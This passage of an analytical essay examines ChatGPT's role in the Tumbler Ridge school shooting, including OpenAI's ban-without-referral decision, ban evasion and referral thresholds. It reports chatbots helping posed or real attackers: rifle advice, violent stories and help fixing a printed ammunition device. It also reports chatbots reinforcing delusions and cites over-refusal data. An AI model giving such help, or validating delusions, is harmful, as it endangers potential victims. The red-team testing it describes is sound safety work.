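To answer the claim that these updates made violent content easier to get, OpenAI relies largely on her complaint about the newer versions. A Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), gives slightly more of that message than Bot Mutiny does. In it, she says she does not like the new ChatGPT and thinks the new models are bad. The wording is translated, so it is weak evidence, but the mention of models suggests that she had noticed more than a change in the app. Bot Mutiny says OpenAI filed its motion to dismiss on 7 December,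 but IT之家 reports that the company filed it weeks earlier and that only a less redacted version came out that day.

Neither outlet names the updates, and OpenAI made many changes that autumn, some tightening ChatGPT's safeguards and others loosening them. In October it announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. It said the new version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers in these conversations. Those figures covered psychosis, mania, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot, but not violence against other people, so they are weak evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to a would-be attacker.

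The same month, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and would now relax the restrictions in most cases. He also promised a version with more of the personality that people had liked in GPT-4o, and in November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which it described as warmer. A general promise to relax restrictions is poor evidence that the model became more permissive with violent material in particular, though a plaintiff's lawyer could cite this sequence of events.

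The two sides may be describing the same replies. Safe completions are designed to reduce the number of flat refusals. Someone reading the logs in order could see short refusals in the summer and long answers on violent subjects in the autumn, and honestly conclude that the material had become easier to get. OpenAI could see that those same answers left out the dangerous specifics and call them safer. To settle this, someone would have to compare the content of the answers before and after each update, not just count refusals, ideally by sending the shooter's prompts to both versions of the model.

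Her complaint helps OpenAI's case, though less than the company suggests. Thousands of users complained about GPT-5 after it came out, many because they found it colder than GPT-4o, and she might have been one of them. Even if the safe completions drove her away, that is little evidence of how ChatGPT answered her earlier in the autumn, including about the device.

### Tests with invented attackers

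Follman ran his own tests in the spring of 2026, after all the disputed updates, and reported them in Mother Jones. In late March he asked ChatGPT how to keep a common type of rifle working reliably, something an attacker might want to know, without mentioning any sinister purpose. ChatGPT immediately gave him a seven-point list and offered to tailor it to his own gun. In early April he asked again and added that he planned to practise "shooting a lot of things in a short amount of time." ChatGPT gave him another detailed list and assured him that the gun would handle it well.

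The March test shows very little, because sport shooters ask that question constantly and the answer is in the manual. The April test is stronger evidence, because the added phrase was a reason for caution and the reply became more encouraging, but a person at a shooting range could have written that prompt too. Follman reported two prompts from one tester, and he did not say which model replied or how often it might have answered differently. His tests show that such answers were available that spring, but not how common they were.

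A larger study, *Killer Apps*, came out in March 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. They first showed signs of distress, then brought up past attacks, and then asked about targets and weapons.

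Eight of the ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, usually gave some help. Perplexity did so every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses. The other two, Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused 68 per cent and 54 per cent of the time.

This design is much closer to the Tumbler Ridge chats than Follman's is, because the scripts put the warning signs and the dangerous question in the same conversation. A chatbot that helped had therefore seen more than an innocent question. Within weeks of the disputed updates, while Van Rootselaar still had her second account, the researchers could still get ChatGPT to help. That doesn't prove that the updates made things worse, since nobody ran the same scripts in the summer, but it makes it hard to argue that they had solved the problem.

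The study counts a reply as help if it contains information an attacker could use, even if that information is public, such as a campus map on a school's website. It therefore treats a map and tactical advice as the same failure. The conversations were also short and scripted, so the study probably understates what a patient user could obtain over several months.

The companies have since replaced most of the models in these tests. A senior figure in the AI industry told Mother Jones in the spring that recent training had improved ChatGPT's guardrails, but also thought that many company leaders overestimate how far the technology itself can reduce the danger. Rerunning the *Killer Apps* scripts on the current models would take few resources and be more informative than either opinion.

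### The case against refusing more

OpenAI could have prevented some of these replies by training ChatGPT to refuse anything that touched on shootings, but it would mostly have refused people who weren't planning one. ChatGPT was handling more than 2.5 billion queries a day by the spring of 2026. If only one in 100,000 concerned how shootings happen, that would be more than 25,000 a day. A tiny fraction would come from people planning a massacre, and the rest from people such as novelists, hunters, criminologists, teachers planning a drill and frightened pupils.

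Models that refuse too readily also reject harmless requests. For *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a running computer program. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused more than a third of them outright.

Refusals can do harm as well. A parent might find an odd piece of printed plastic in a teenager's bedroom, photograph it and ask ChatGPT what it is. Her picture could be almost the same as the one Van Rootselaar sent. A model trained to avoid the whole subject would refuse to answer her when a plain answer could matter most. From a good safe completion, she would learn what the object was and why she should take it seriously, but not how to make it work better.

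The argument for permissiveness is therefore strong for fiction and general facts, but weaker for the replies that look worst in this case. Refusing to help redesign an ammunition device would slightly inconvenience lawful hobbyists. Refusing to advise a banned user on how to escape the next flag would barely affect honest people, because OpenAI could send them to its published rules and appeals process. The stories are harder to deal with, because any rule loose enough for a crime writer will also allow much of what the shooter asked for, unless the system takes account of who keeps asking.

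## Why did OpenAI ban the account but not call the police?

Safeguards that check one request at a time can miss a user who keeps coming back, but OpenAI's staff can review a whole account, and they reviewed Van Rootselaar's in June 2025. Breaking OpenAI's usage rules was enough for a ban, but a police referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company's leaders decided that she had broken the rules but did not pose that risk.

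### June 2025, step by step

Most of what the public knows about that month comes from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence, and that automated review had flagged them. OpenAI has confirmed the flag. In her letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, O’Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers then had to determine whether Van Rootselaar had broken the rules and whether the account warranted a referral.

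The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw her writing as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. These details come from unnamed people, but OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

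Some retellings have changed who made the decision. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen staffers decided not to alert anyone, whereas the Journal reported that some employees argued for a referral and the leaders turned it down. RCMP Staff Sergeant Kris Clark called the Journal's headline "somewhat misleading" because OpenAI had flagged the account internally but told the police nothing until after the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026).

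The disagreement doesn't prove that the leaders were wrong. The Journal did not report how many of the dozen wanted to call the police, so it is unclear whether the leaders sided with the majority or overruled nearly everyone who had studied the case.

### The claim that a political team decided

The Journal did not name the leaders, but survivors who sued in September allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the veteran political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this.

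The decision would look worse if the plaintiffs could prove that OpenAI's global affairs team took part in it. A safety manager who set the threshold for referrals too high would have misjudged a risk, whereas a political team might have been worrying about how it would look for a chatbot company to report its users. The team could also have had a proper reason to be involved, since a report to a foreign police force raises questions about that country's laws. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that the triggers for referrals can vary with each country's regulations. He also said that the company's safety leaders took preventing harm very seriously. Internal messages from June 2025 would probably show what the global affairs team discussed, if it took part.

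The September complaints go further than the Journal, alleging that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning the attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The Journal's sources described employees who feared violence, which is different from knowing about a plan. Van Rootselaar was still raising the idea of attacking her old school instead of a mall in January 2026, according to the FBI's complaint against Bryant, so there may have been no settled plan the previous June.

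### What "credible and imminent" required

OpenAI has described its test in slightly different ways. Its spokeswoman told the Journal that the test was a credible and imminent risk, but O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Planning is narrower than risk, because someone can be dangerous for months before making a plan that a reviewer would recognise.

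The imminence requirement is the hardest to defend in hindsight. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen the attack might have had to conclude that it was not imminent. The requirement suits an emergency, such as someone loading a gun, much better than a slow build-up, even though a slow build-up gives other people more time to step in.

OpenAI's threshold required it to judge how credible the danger was before telling the police, but its reviewers could see only what she had typed. Local police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Mother Jones adds that she had been hospitalized involuntarily, and that police had gone to the home in 2023 after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. OpenAI probably knew none of this unless she had mentioned it to ChatGPT. The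 police, who knew about the guns and the fire, could have checked how credible the danger was, but they didn't know about the chats.

OpenAI told the Journal that when deciding whether to call the police, it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. In August 2025, two months after the ban, it published a summary of its policy. A small team would review the conversations of users who were planning to harm others. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement", so the policy did not require a referral even then.

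When a company bans a user without referring her to the police, she learns that it has noticed her, and it can no longer see what she does unless she comes back. Her family, her doctors and the police are no better informed. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that OpenAI seemed to be limiting its corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." That was an outsider's guess at the motive, but his description of the effect is fair. A threat-assessment specialist with decades of experience told the magazine that people often work around bans and carry on. In one recent case, the specialist said, someone got past a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to the intended victims from at least ten email accounts.

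### How the second account escaped notice

Van Rootselaar was able to return to ChatGPT, so she did not need another chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but she did not explain why it had missed Van Rootselaar.

Online companies commonly link accounts through shared details such as a phone number, payment card, device or network address. A banned user can avoid some of these matches by using a new email address and a different device. But once OpenAI had a name to search for, it found the second account within about two weeks at most. That suggests its records already contained something connecting the account to her, which the automatic system either did not check or did not treat as strong enough evidence. Such caution can be reasonable. If the connection was only a name, for example, automatically banning everyone who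 shared it would shut out many unrelated people.

OpenAI's software could have flagged the second account for violent content even without recognising that its owner had already been banned. O'Leary's letter addresses the failure to recognise her but doesn't mention whether OpenAI ever flagged the new conversations.

The software may have missed these conversations. If it flagged them, a reviewer may have dismissed them as low risk, or the flag may have sat in a queue. O'Leary also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds at which OpenAI's automated systems detect possible violent activity, which hints slightly that the software had been too lenient. A backlog is plausible too, because Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to get through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing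 ones. Neither piece of evidence is specific to this account.

Because OpenAI had not linked the two accounts, even a reviewer who read the new conversations would have seen a user with no record, rather than one who had lost an account over violent content, evaded the ban and returned to the same subject.

### When OpenAI told the police

On 11 February, the day after the shooting, OpenAI employees met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening a satellite office in Canada. They did not mention that the company had banned the shooter. The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter’s ChatGPT history* cites a statement from the premier's office to the Globe and Mail for this. The next day OpenAI asked its provincial contact for help in reaching the RCMP, and the province's director of policing and law-enforcement services connected them.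 According to the premier's office, the company never told any member of the government that it might have evidence about the shootings.

OpenAI may have hidden an embarrassing fact from a government whose goodwill it wanted, but the employees at the meeting may not have known about the account. Staff who work on office openings don't normally see safety cases, and somebody first had to match the shooter's name to a user. In a criminal investigation, it is also normal to give evidence to the police and not to politicians. These reasons explain the silence at the meeting better than they answer the premier's complaint that nobody told the government afterwards, because OpenAI could have told officials that it had relevant information without handing over the chats.

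Two days after the massacre, OpenAI had to ask an official how to reach Canada's national police force, so it probably had no established way to refer a case to the force in June 2025 either. In her letter, O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as federal ministers had asked.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting with Solomon and other ministers in Ottawa on 24 February. She wrote that mental-health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases. The company had also made its criteria more flexible, because someone who poses an imminent risk may never tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing of an attack. She promised better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous, and said ChatGPT would direct distressed users to local help.

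She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. That claim is hard to verify, because the company made it after eight people had died, when a different answer would have been hard to defend. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy statement from 28 April, still uses the words "imminent and credible". It describes an in-depth investigation with "structured criteria" for the most serious cases but doesn't include those criteria. OpenAI seems to have changed how reviewers apply the test more than the test itself.

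Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with the outside experts "several months ago", so that work must have started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI had a record of an account that met its current standard, and nobody had gone back to it. Reopening old cases would have been a lot of work, but a company that relaxes its test for danger has an obvious reason to do it. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes and got no answer.

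Solomon seems to have noticed the same gap. In early March he asked Altman to have OpenAI review every message it had flagged over the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026).

In April, Altman apologised in a letter to a local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities, Fortune reported. The apology did not necessarily mean he thought his staff had misapplied the rules they had at the time. In its lawsuit, British Columbia treats the apology as hollow, alleging that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

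### Referrals since the shooting

OpenAI said on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. With more than 800 million users, that is roughly one referral for every four million users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of referrals that led to arrests. The number therefore can't show whether OpenAI refers more people than it did in 2025, or whether any of these cases came from the review that Solomon requested.

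OpenAI reports far more users over child sexual abuse. It sent 126,597 reports, or about 700 a day, to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. American law requires those reports. Software can recognise many of the images by comparing them with known ones, but there is no comparable collection of text written by people who went on to kill.

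Some referrals have been useful. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays a USA Today report, describes how OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described plans to rape and murder his former girlfriend. He had written that he would kill her before the end of the month. Sheriff's officers checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media. He pleaded guilty in August to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

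The referral in the Florida case worked well because the police could compare the chats with evidence from the victim. But the case is a poor test of the looser criteria, because the man had named a target and a deadline and so might have met the June 2025 threshold too.

A Brazilian case is harder to judge. According to Rijo, OpenAI cited it as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots. Authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

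The officer who read the Florida man's records also had only his side of the conversation. Leaving out ChatGPT's replies protects no one's privacy, except perhaps the company's, and makes the user's messages harder to interpret. To understand a violent passage, an officer needs to know whether the user volunteered it or the chatbot had just offered to continue a thriller. If OpenAI had referred Van Rootselaar in the same way, the police would have seen her requests but not ChatGPT's replies.

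OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to including referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Without some measure of how many referrals were mistaken, readers will learn little from the reports about whether the referral threshold is right.

### Why false alarms are so common

The argument for a high threshold depends mostly on arithmetic. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a chatbot has 1 billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. If the company's software catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.01 per cent of everyone else, it flags 900 planners and about 100,000 harmless people. More than 99 per cent of its alarms are false because there are so many more harmless users than planners.

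Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations. If they pass on 80 per cent of the true alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones, the police hear about 720 planners and 2,000 harmless people. The company can move the threshold by telling its reviewers to be stricter or more lenient. The table compares this middle setting with two others, which are also invented.

| Reviewers' threshold | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Referrals that are correct | Planners missed |
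|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: pass on 40% of true alarms and 0.1% of false ones | 360 | 100 | 78% | 640 |
| Middle: pass on 80% and 2% | 720 | 2,000 | 26% | 280 |
| Lenient: pass on 95% and 10% | 855 | 10,000 | 8% | 145 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one finds 360 more planners but sends the police after 1,900 more harmless people, about five for each extra planner. Moving from the middle setting to the lenient one finds only 135 more planners and sends the police after 8,000 more harmless people, about 59 for each extra planner. The first change might well be worth it, but the second would be much harder to justify. No setting finds every planner, because the software missed 100 of them before any reviewer was involved.

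Making the software more sensitive also gives reviewers more alarms to read. At ten minutes per conversation, the 100,900 alarms in the example would take about nine people a year. Suppose a more sensitive version catches 95 per cent of planners but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 50 more planners but produce about a million alarms, which would take nearly 90 people a year to read. A small team with that many alarms would read the worst conversations late or not at all.

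This arithmetic supports having a threshold, but it is a weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By the time OpenAI's leaders considered Van Rootselaar, the software had flagged her, and some of the people who had read what she wrote wanted to call the police. In the example, an account flagged only by the software has less than a 1 per cent chance of belonging to a planner, but the chance rises to about one in four once reviewers applying the middle threshold have passed it on. Many people would want the police to know about a one-in-four chance that someone was planning a killing. OpenAI may have data that would give a real figure for cases like hers, but it has not published any.

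### Warnings that nobody passes on

After many mass shootings, investigators have found that a parent, a teacher and a colleague each noticed something worrying, but nobody combined what they knew. Threat-assessment practitioners try to prevent this by gathering information from several sources before they decide how serious a case is and what to do about it. On this view, OpenAI needed to pass what it had to someone who could find out more, even if it was not sure that Van Rootselaar was dangerous.

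The invented numbers show how a police records check could help. Suppose that, among the 2,720 people the reviewers refer under the middle threshold, half of the planners have a police record involving guns or violence, but only 5 per cent of the harmless people do. A records check would pick out 360 planners and 100 harmless people, so nearly four in five of that group would be real planners. The police would also still have the names of the other 360 planners, whom the reviewers would not have referred under a strict threshold. OpenAI can't run such a check itself. In Van Rootselaar's case, a check would have shown that officers had once taken guns from her home.

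An American law-enforcement official who leads threat-assessment work told Mother Jones that organisations often worry about a person, consider the consequences of a wrongful report, and "then they talk themselves out of it". That resembles the Journal's account of June 2025. But threat assessors learn mostly from cases where a warning came before an attack or someone was worried enough to call them. They see far fewer of the people who wrote something equally alarming and never hurt anyone, so they may overestimate how well a violent chat predicts violence.

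They have a stronger point about suicide. Many mass shooters are suicidal, and Van Rootselaar had a history of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's August 2025 policy treated self-harm separately and ruled out reporting it to the police, out of respect for privacy. That rule is humane for most suicidal people, because a police visit could frighten or endanger them. It works less well for someone who writes mostly about killing herself and occasionally about killing others, because a reviewer could easily put her in the wrong category.

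### The privacy objection

Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism and now campaigns for civil liberties, doubts that more reporting to police would help much. "We know that this kind of monitoring produces lots of false alarms," he told Mother Jones. He also said that police have often failed to respond properly to the reports they did receive. The Tumbler Ridge case gives some support to that second point, since officers already knew the household and the confiscated guns had been returned. German still thinks companies should be liable when a product encourages people to do harm, which would press them to focus more on what the chatbot says and less on monitoring its users.

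Meredith Whittaker is the president of Signal, an encrypted messaging service that cannot read its users' messages. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), her interviewer introduces her as someone who can explain why giving up privacy for safety might be a bad trade. He acknowledges a drawback of her approach, which is that there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that nobody at the company knows about. Whittaker has opposed proposals in Britain and the European Union to make messaging services scan private messages.

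ChatGPT is a different kind of service, because OpenAI's computers have to process a message to answer it. OpenAI was also already scanning conversations, and its employees had read Van Rootselaar's. Referring her to the police would have exposed her further, but it would have required no new surveillance of her. The privacy objection is much stronger for other users. If companies had to report dangerous users, they would have reason to scan more conversations and keep them for longer. People who have frightening thoughts but no intention of acting on them might stop describing those thoughts to a chatbot that could have told them where to get help.

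Companies might also report doubtful cases to protect themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five concerned threats that users had typed to Claude. Anthropic gave the police information identifying those users, even when its own security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Any employer might do the same when its own people are the target, so this is not a typical case. But it shows that a company can be willing to report threats it doubts when it would itself suffer from staying silent.

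After the shooting, Canadian officials and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before the police were involved, according to CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic. A harmless novelist would then be more likely to get a phone call from a psychologist than a visit from an armed officer. Because false alarms would do less damage, OpenAI could share weaker warnings. But it would still be showing outsiders the private conversations of many people who had done nothing wrong, and the experts wouldn't know much more than OpenAI's reviewers did unless they had access to police and health records.

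## Did the conversations contribute to the attack?

Van Rootselaar wrote to ChatGPT about mass killing for months and then killed eight people, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the chatbot influenced her. So many people use ChatGPT that some killers would have used it even if it had no effect on anyone. Two days after the September article, a Canadian Press explainer in the Brandon Sun referred to ChatGPT's possible role in "coaching" her. Coaching could mean that ChatGPT gave her the intention to kill, that it strengthened an intention she already had, or that it made the attack easier or deadlier. These are separate claims, and each needs different evidence.

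### Where the intention came from

If ChatGPT had given her the idea, the chat logs should contain ordinary conversations in which the chatbot raised violence first, or talked her into a belief that made killing seem justified. Lawsuits over other deaths allege something similar. Mother Jones describes a Connecticut man who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his paranoia and agreed that her supposed attempt to poison him was a "betrayal". In another suit, a family alleges that Google's Gemini sent a Florida man on delusional missions, one of which brought him, armed, close to carrying out an attack near Miami's airport. Google replied that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models aren't perfect.

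Nothing published about Van Rootselaar resembles those allegations. In the reported exchanges she asked for the violent material, often more than once. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI counted more than 1,800 refusals, and a user refused that often is probably bringing up the forbidden subjects herself.

She was also in serious trouble well before OpenAI flagged her account. She later wrote that she had "a complete break from reality" in 2023, when she took mushrooms and started the fire. She spent weeks that year in treatment in Prince George, several hours' drive away. Doctors admitted her to hospital under British Columbia's Mental Health Act more than once. In its complaint against Bryant, the FBI says she grew angrier and more suicidal after she was institutionalised over the fire. It also says she often talked about shooting relatives and other people, which she attributed to having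 been mistreated.

She also reposted TikTok videos of the person who carried out a 2023 school shooting in Nashville. About five months before her own attack, she joined a forum for footage of real deaths, where she viewed another school shooter's profile. Mother Jones calls such signals "leakage", the term threat assessors use when someone reveals a wish to harm themselves or others. The magazine notes that no scientific evidence shows that gender identity causes mass shootings, although some commentators blamed the attack on Van Rootselaar being transgender.

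This history makes it unlikely that ChatGPT gave her the intention to kill, but doesn't rule that out. The forum account dates from after the ban, and the published evidence doesn't show when she first thought seriously about killing people or what she and ChatGPT had discussed before then. To support the claim that ChatGPT gave her the intention, someone would have to find the first violent conversation in the logs and show what led up to it.

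### How a chatbot might strengthen an intention

Andrea Ringrose, a leading threat-assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that she and her colleagues were seeing "facilitated fixation". She described vulnerable people who dwell on their feelings and look for someone to confirm that those feelings are justified. A chatbot can do that and also help them research weapons or ways to avoid surveillance. Within minutes, they may have a plan they couldn't have put together alone.

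A specialist with psychiatric expertise thinks practical help also strengthens the fixation. He told the magazine that the people in his recent cases were insecure, and that getting technical information gave them "a feeling of power, of getting away with something". If he is right, an answer about a gun could strengthen someone's intention even if it taught them nothing useful. This matters in Van Rootselaar's case because several of the replies newspapers have quoted would have been of little practical use to her.

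The practitioners were more careful about causes than some headlines. One told the magazine that individual cases don't prove the technology alone can cause violence, since a shooter's motives are usually complex and have several influences. Their evidence also has limits they can do little about. The cases are confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Most of the psychiatric specialist's cases involved a risk of violence in corporate workplaces, a very different setting from a teenager's bedroom. Practitioners have no comparison group of equally troubled people who never used a chatbot. Ringrose was also speaking generally, months before the Tumbler Ridge conversations became public.

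The practitioners worry about replies like the stories in which Van Rootselaar was the killer and the compliment on her 3D-printed device. But showing that such replies had an effect would require evidence that she changed after receiving them, such as her telling a friend that ChatGPT understood her, or moving from fantasy to preparation soon after a long session of violent stories.

The dates allow a rough version of that test. She joined the death-footage forum at about the time she showed ChatGPT the device, in September 2025. Her messages to Bryant about preparing an attack run from November 2025 to the day of the shooting, and she raised the idea of attacking her old school on 6 January. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent after she complained about the autumn updates. If the drop came before November, she did most of her known planning while using ChatGPT much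 less than before.

That would count against the idea that ChatGPT drove the last stage. It wouldn't rule out an effect from months of earlier stories, and even a tenth of heavy use might include some important conversations. The plaintiffs have the complete logs, which should timestamp every message, so they can compare the conversations with the FBI's chronology. Neither side has published such a comparison so far.

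ChatGPT may also have restrained her. OpenAI says more than 500 of its replies recommended professional help, and one of them might have led her to delay the attack by a day or a week. But she had already spent weeks in psychiatric care, so she knew such help existed.

### What Bryant allegedly did

The published evidence that another person encouraged her is much more direct. According to the FBI's complaint, Van Rootselaar and Bryant met on a video-chat site in 2023. When she asked in January whether Bryant would report her for planning an attack on her old school, Bryant allegedly promised not to and added that "people die no matter what."

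The FBI also alleges that Bryant gave tactical advice "on how to carry out the murders", according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged for conspiring with Tumbler Ridge killer* (2026). After Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother, she needed to start the family car but didn't know how to drive. Investigators say Bryant explained how to start it and later confirmed that he had watched her video during the attack.

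One alleged message bears more directly on what caused the attack than any published ChatGPT reply. In a court filing, prosecutors say Van Rootselaar told Bryant the day before the shooting that she didn't want to go through with it unless she knew "for certain" that someone would livestream it. If she meant that, she might not have carried out the attack without the promise of an audience. Nothing comparable has emerged about ChatGPT, such as a message in which she made the attack depend on its answer.

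A grand jury indicted Bryant in mid-October, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026). An indictment requires only probable cause. Prosecutors chose which messages to put in the complaint, just as the plaintiffs chose which ChatGPT replies to quote, though the complaint includes Bryant's attempt to talk the shooter out of the attack.

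Bryant's alleged role makes ChatGPT's contribution harder to isolate, because even if the shooter became more determined during the winter, she was also exchanging messages with a human confidant at the time. But it doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed too. A person can have several sources of encouragement, and someone who already has one may be more receptive to the next.

### Whether it made the attack easier or deadlier

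Physical evidence could settle much of this claim. Police recovered guns from the school. If the printed ammunition device that ChatGPT allegedly helped her fix was with them, that would link the advice to the attack. Investigators could then examine whether the device had worked, whether the advice had improved it and whether anyone was hurt as a result. If she did not bring the device, the exchange would still be evidence of the kind of help ChatGPT would give, but it would have had no practical effect on the shooting.

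The RCMP hasn't given the public enough information to decide. The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026) reports that by early October the force still hadn't said which kinds of gun Van Rootselaar used, and that the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said disclosing this would be "irresponsible". It also quotes PolySeSouvient, a Canadian gun-control group, pointing out that her messages to Bryant show she understood how ammunition devices can make a gun deadlier. She could have learned that from ChatGPT, but a young person who had been around guns for years could easily have known it already.

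She had been around guns for years. Around 2022 her mother promoted her YouTube channel on social media, saying it covered hunting, self-reliance and guns. Videos on the channel show her shooting at a range. She held a minor's firearms licence, which let her borrow ordinary hunting guns for approved purposes, until it expired in 2024. General information about firearms would probably have taught her less than it would a beginner. Help with a specific fault in a part she had designed or printed could have taught her more, because people don't learn to fix such faults by shooting at a range.

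The campus scenario is less closely linked to the attack than its content suggests. ChatGPT described how a type of gun would perform in a crowded room, but police have said the shooter's main weapon at the school was a modified rifle, a different type. She had a second long gun there, and police haven't published enough about it to rule out a match. The scenario may still have encouraged her fantasies, but it doesn't seem to have determined how she armed herself.

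Whether ChatGPT helped with explosives is harder to assess. The FBI alleges that Van Rootselaar set off a crude explosive device inside the school, and prosecutors say that Bryant paid for an item needed to use it. Follman has said that Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT accounts contained discussions of explosives, without saying how the chatbot answered. All six people who died at the school were shot, so the device doesn't appear to have killed anyone. It might have caused some of the other injuries, since only two of the 27 people who needed treatment had gunshot wounds. Any proof that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar usable help will be in the passages that stay sealed.

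In her last conversation, on the day of the attack, she asked ChatGPT what time of day school shootings happen. If she asked before the attack and chose her hour because of the answer, ChatGPT contributed to the timing. But she could also have been curious about a decision she had already made. The messages she sent Bryant that day might show which it was.

### What a referral in June 2025 could have changed

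Even if ChatGPT's replies had no effect on Van Rootselaar, it might have mattered that OpenAI did not alert Canadian police. Whether it did depends on what the police would have done with a report about someone they had already met several times.

Police already had a good deal of information when OpenAI banned the account. Officers had last gone to the home in the spring of 2025, at most a few months before the ban, over mental-health problems that included self-harm. They also knew about the fire. Within the two years before the attack, they had seized guns from the house under the Criminal Code, though the exact date isn't public.

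The chats would have given police new information, because the earlier calls were mostly about a young person who was a danger to herself, while OpenAI's reviewers had several days of writing about shooting other people. An officer who knew about both might have judged the household very differently. Police in British Columbia can take someone to a doctor to be examined if the person seems to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger others. Under Canadian law, they can also seize guns for safety reasons and ask a judge for permission to keep them.

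A referral had the clearest chance of making a difference to the decision to return the guns. Their owner applied successfully to get them back. A relative told the Globe and Mail that this happened roughly a month before the shooting, which would be about seven months after the ban. If the relative was right, a report from OpenAI could have been in the file at the time of the decision.

It is disputed whether keeping those guns would have disarmed her. In February the RCMP said they had never seized the main gun from the school or the one from the home. But in The Canadian Press' account of the FBI complaint against Bryant, Van Rootselaar wrote of carrying out her "plan" with a gun that police had confiscated and then returned. That is evidence only that she intended to use it. Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* describes a later filing,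 from November, which alleges that she did use a returned gun. The RCMP's first statement came three days after the shooting, when mistakes are common, but the claim in the November filing is an allegation rather than a finding.

If the November filing is right, the argument for a referral becomes much stronger, and so does the argument that the police already had enough information to keep the gun. If the RCMP's February statement is right, she would still have had the main weapon. She also sent Bryant photographs of guns in 2025, so she may have had access to others while police held the seized ones.

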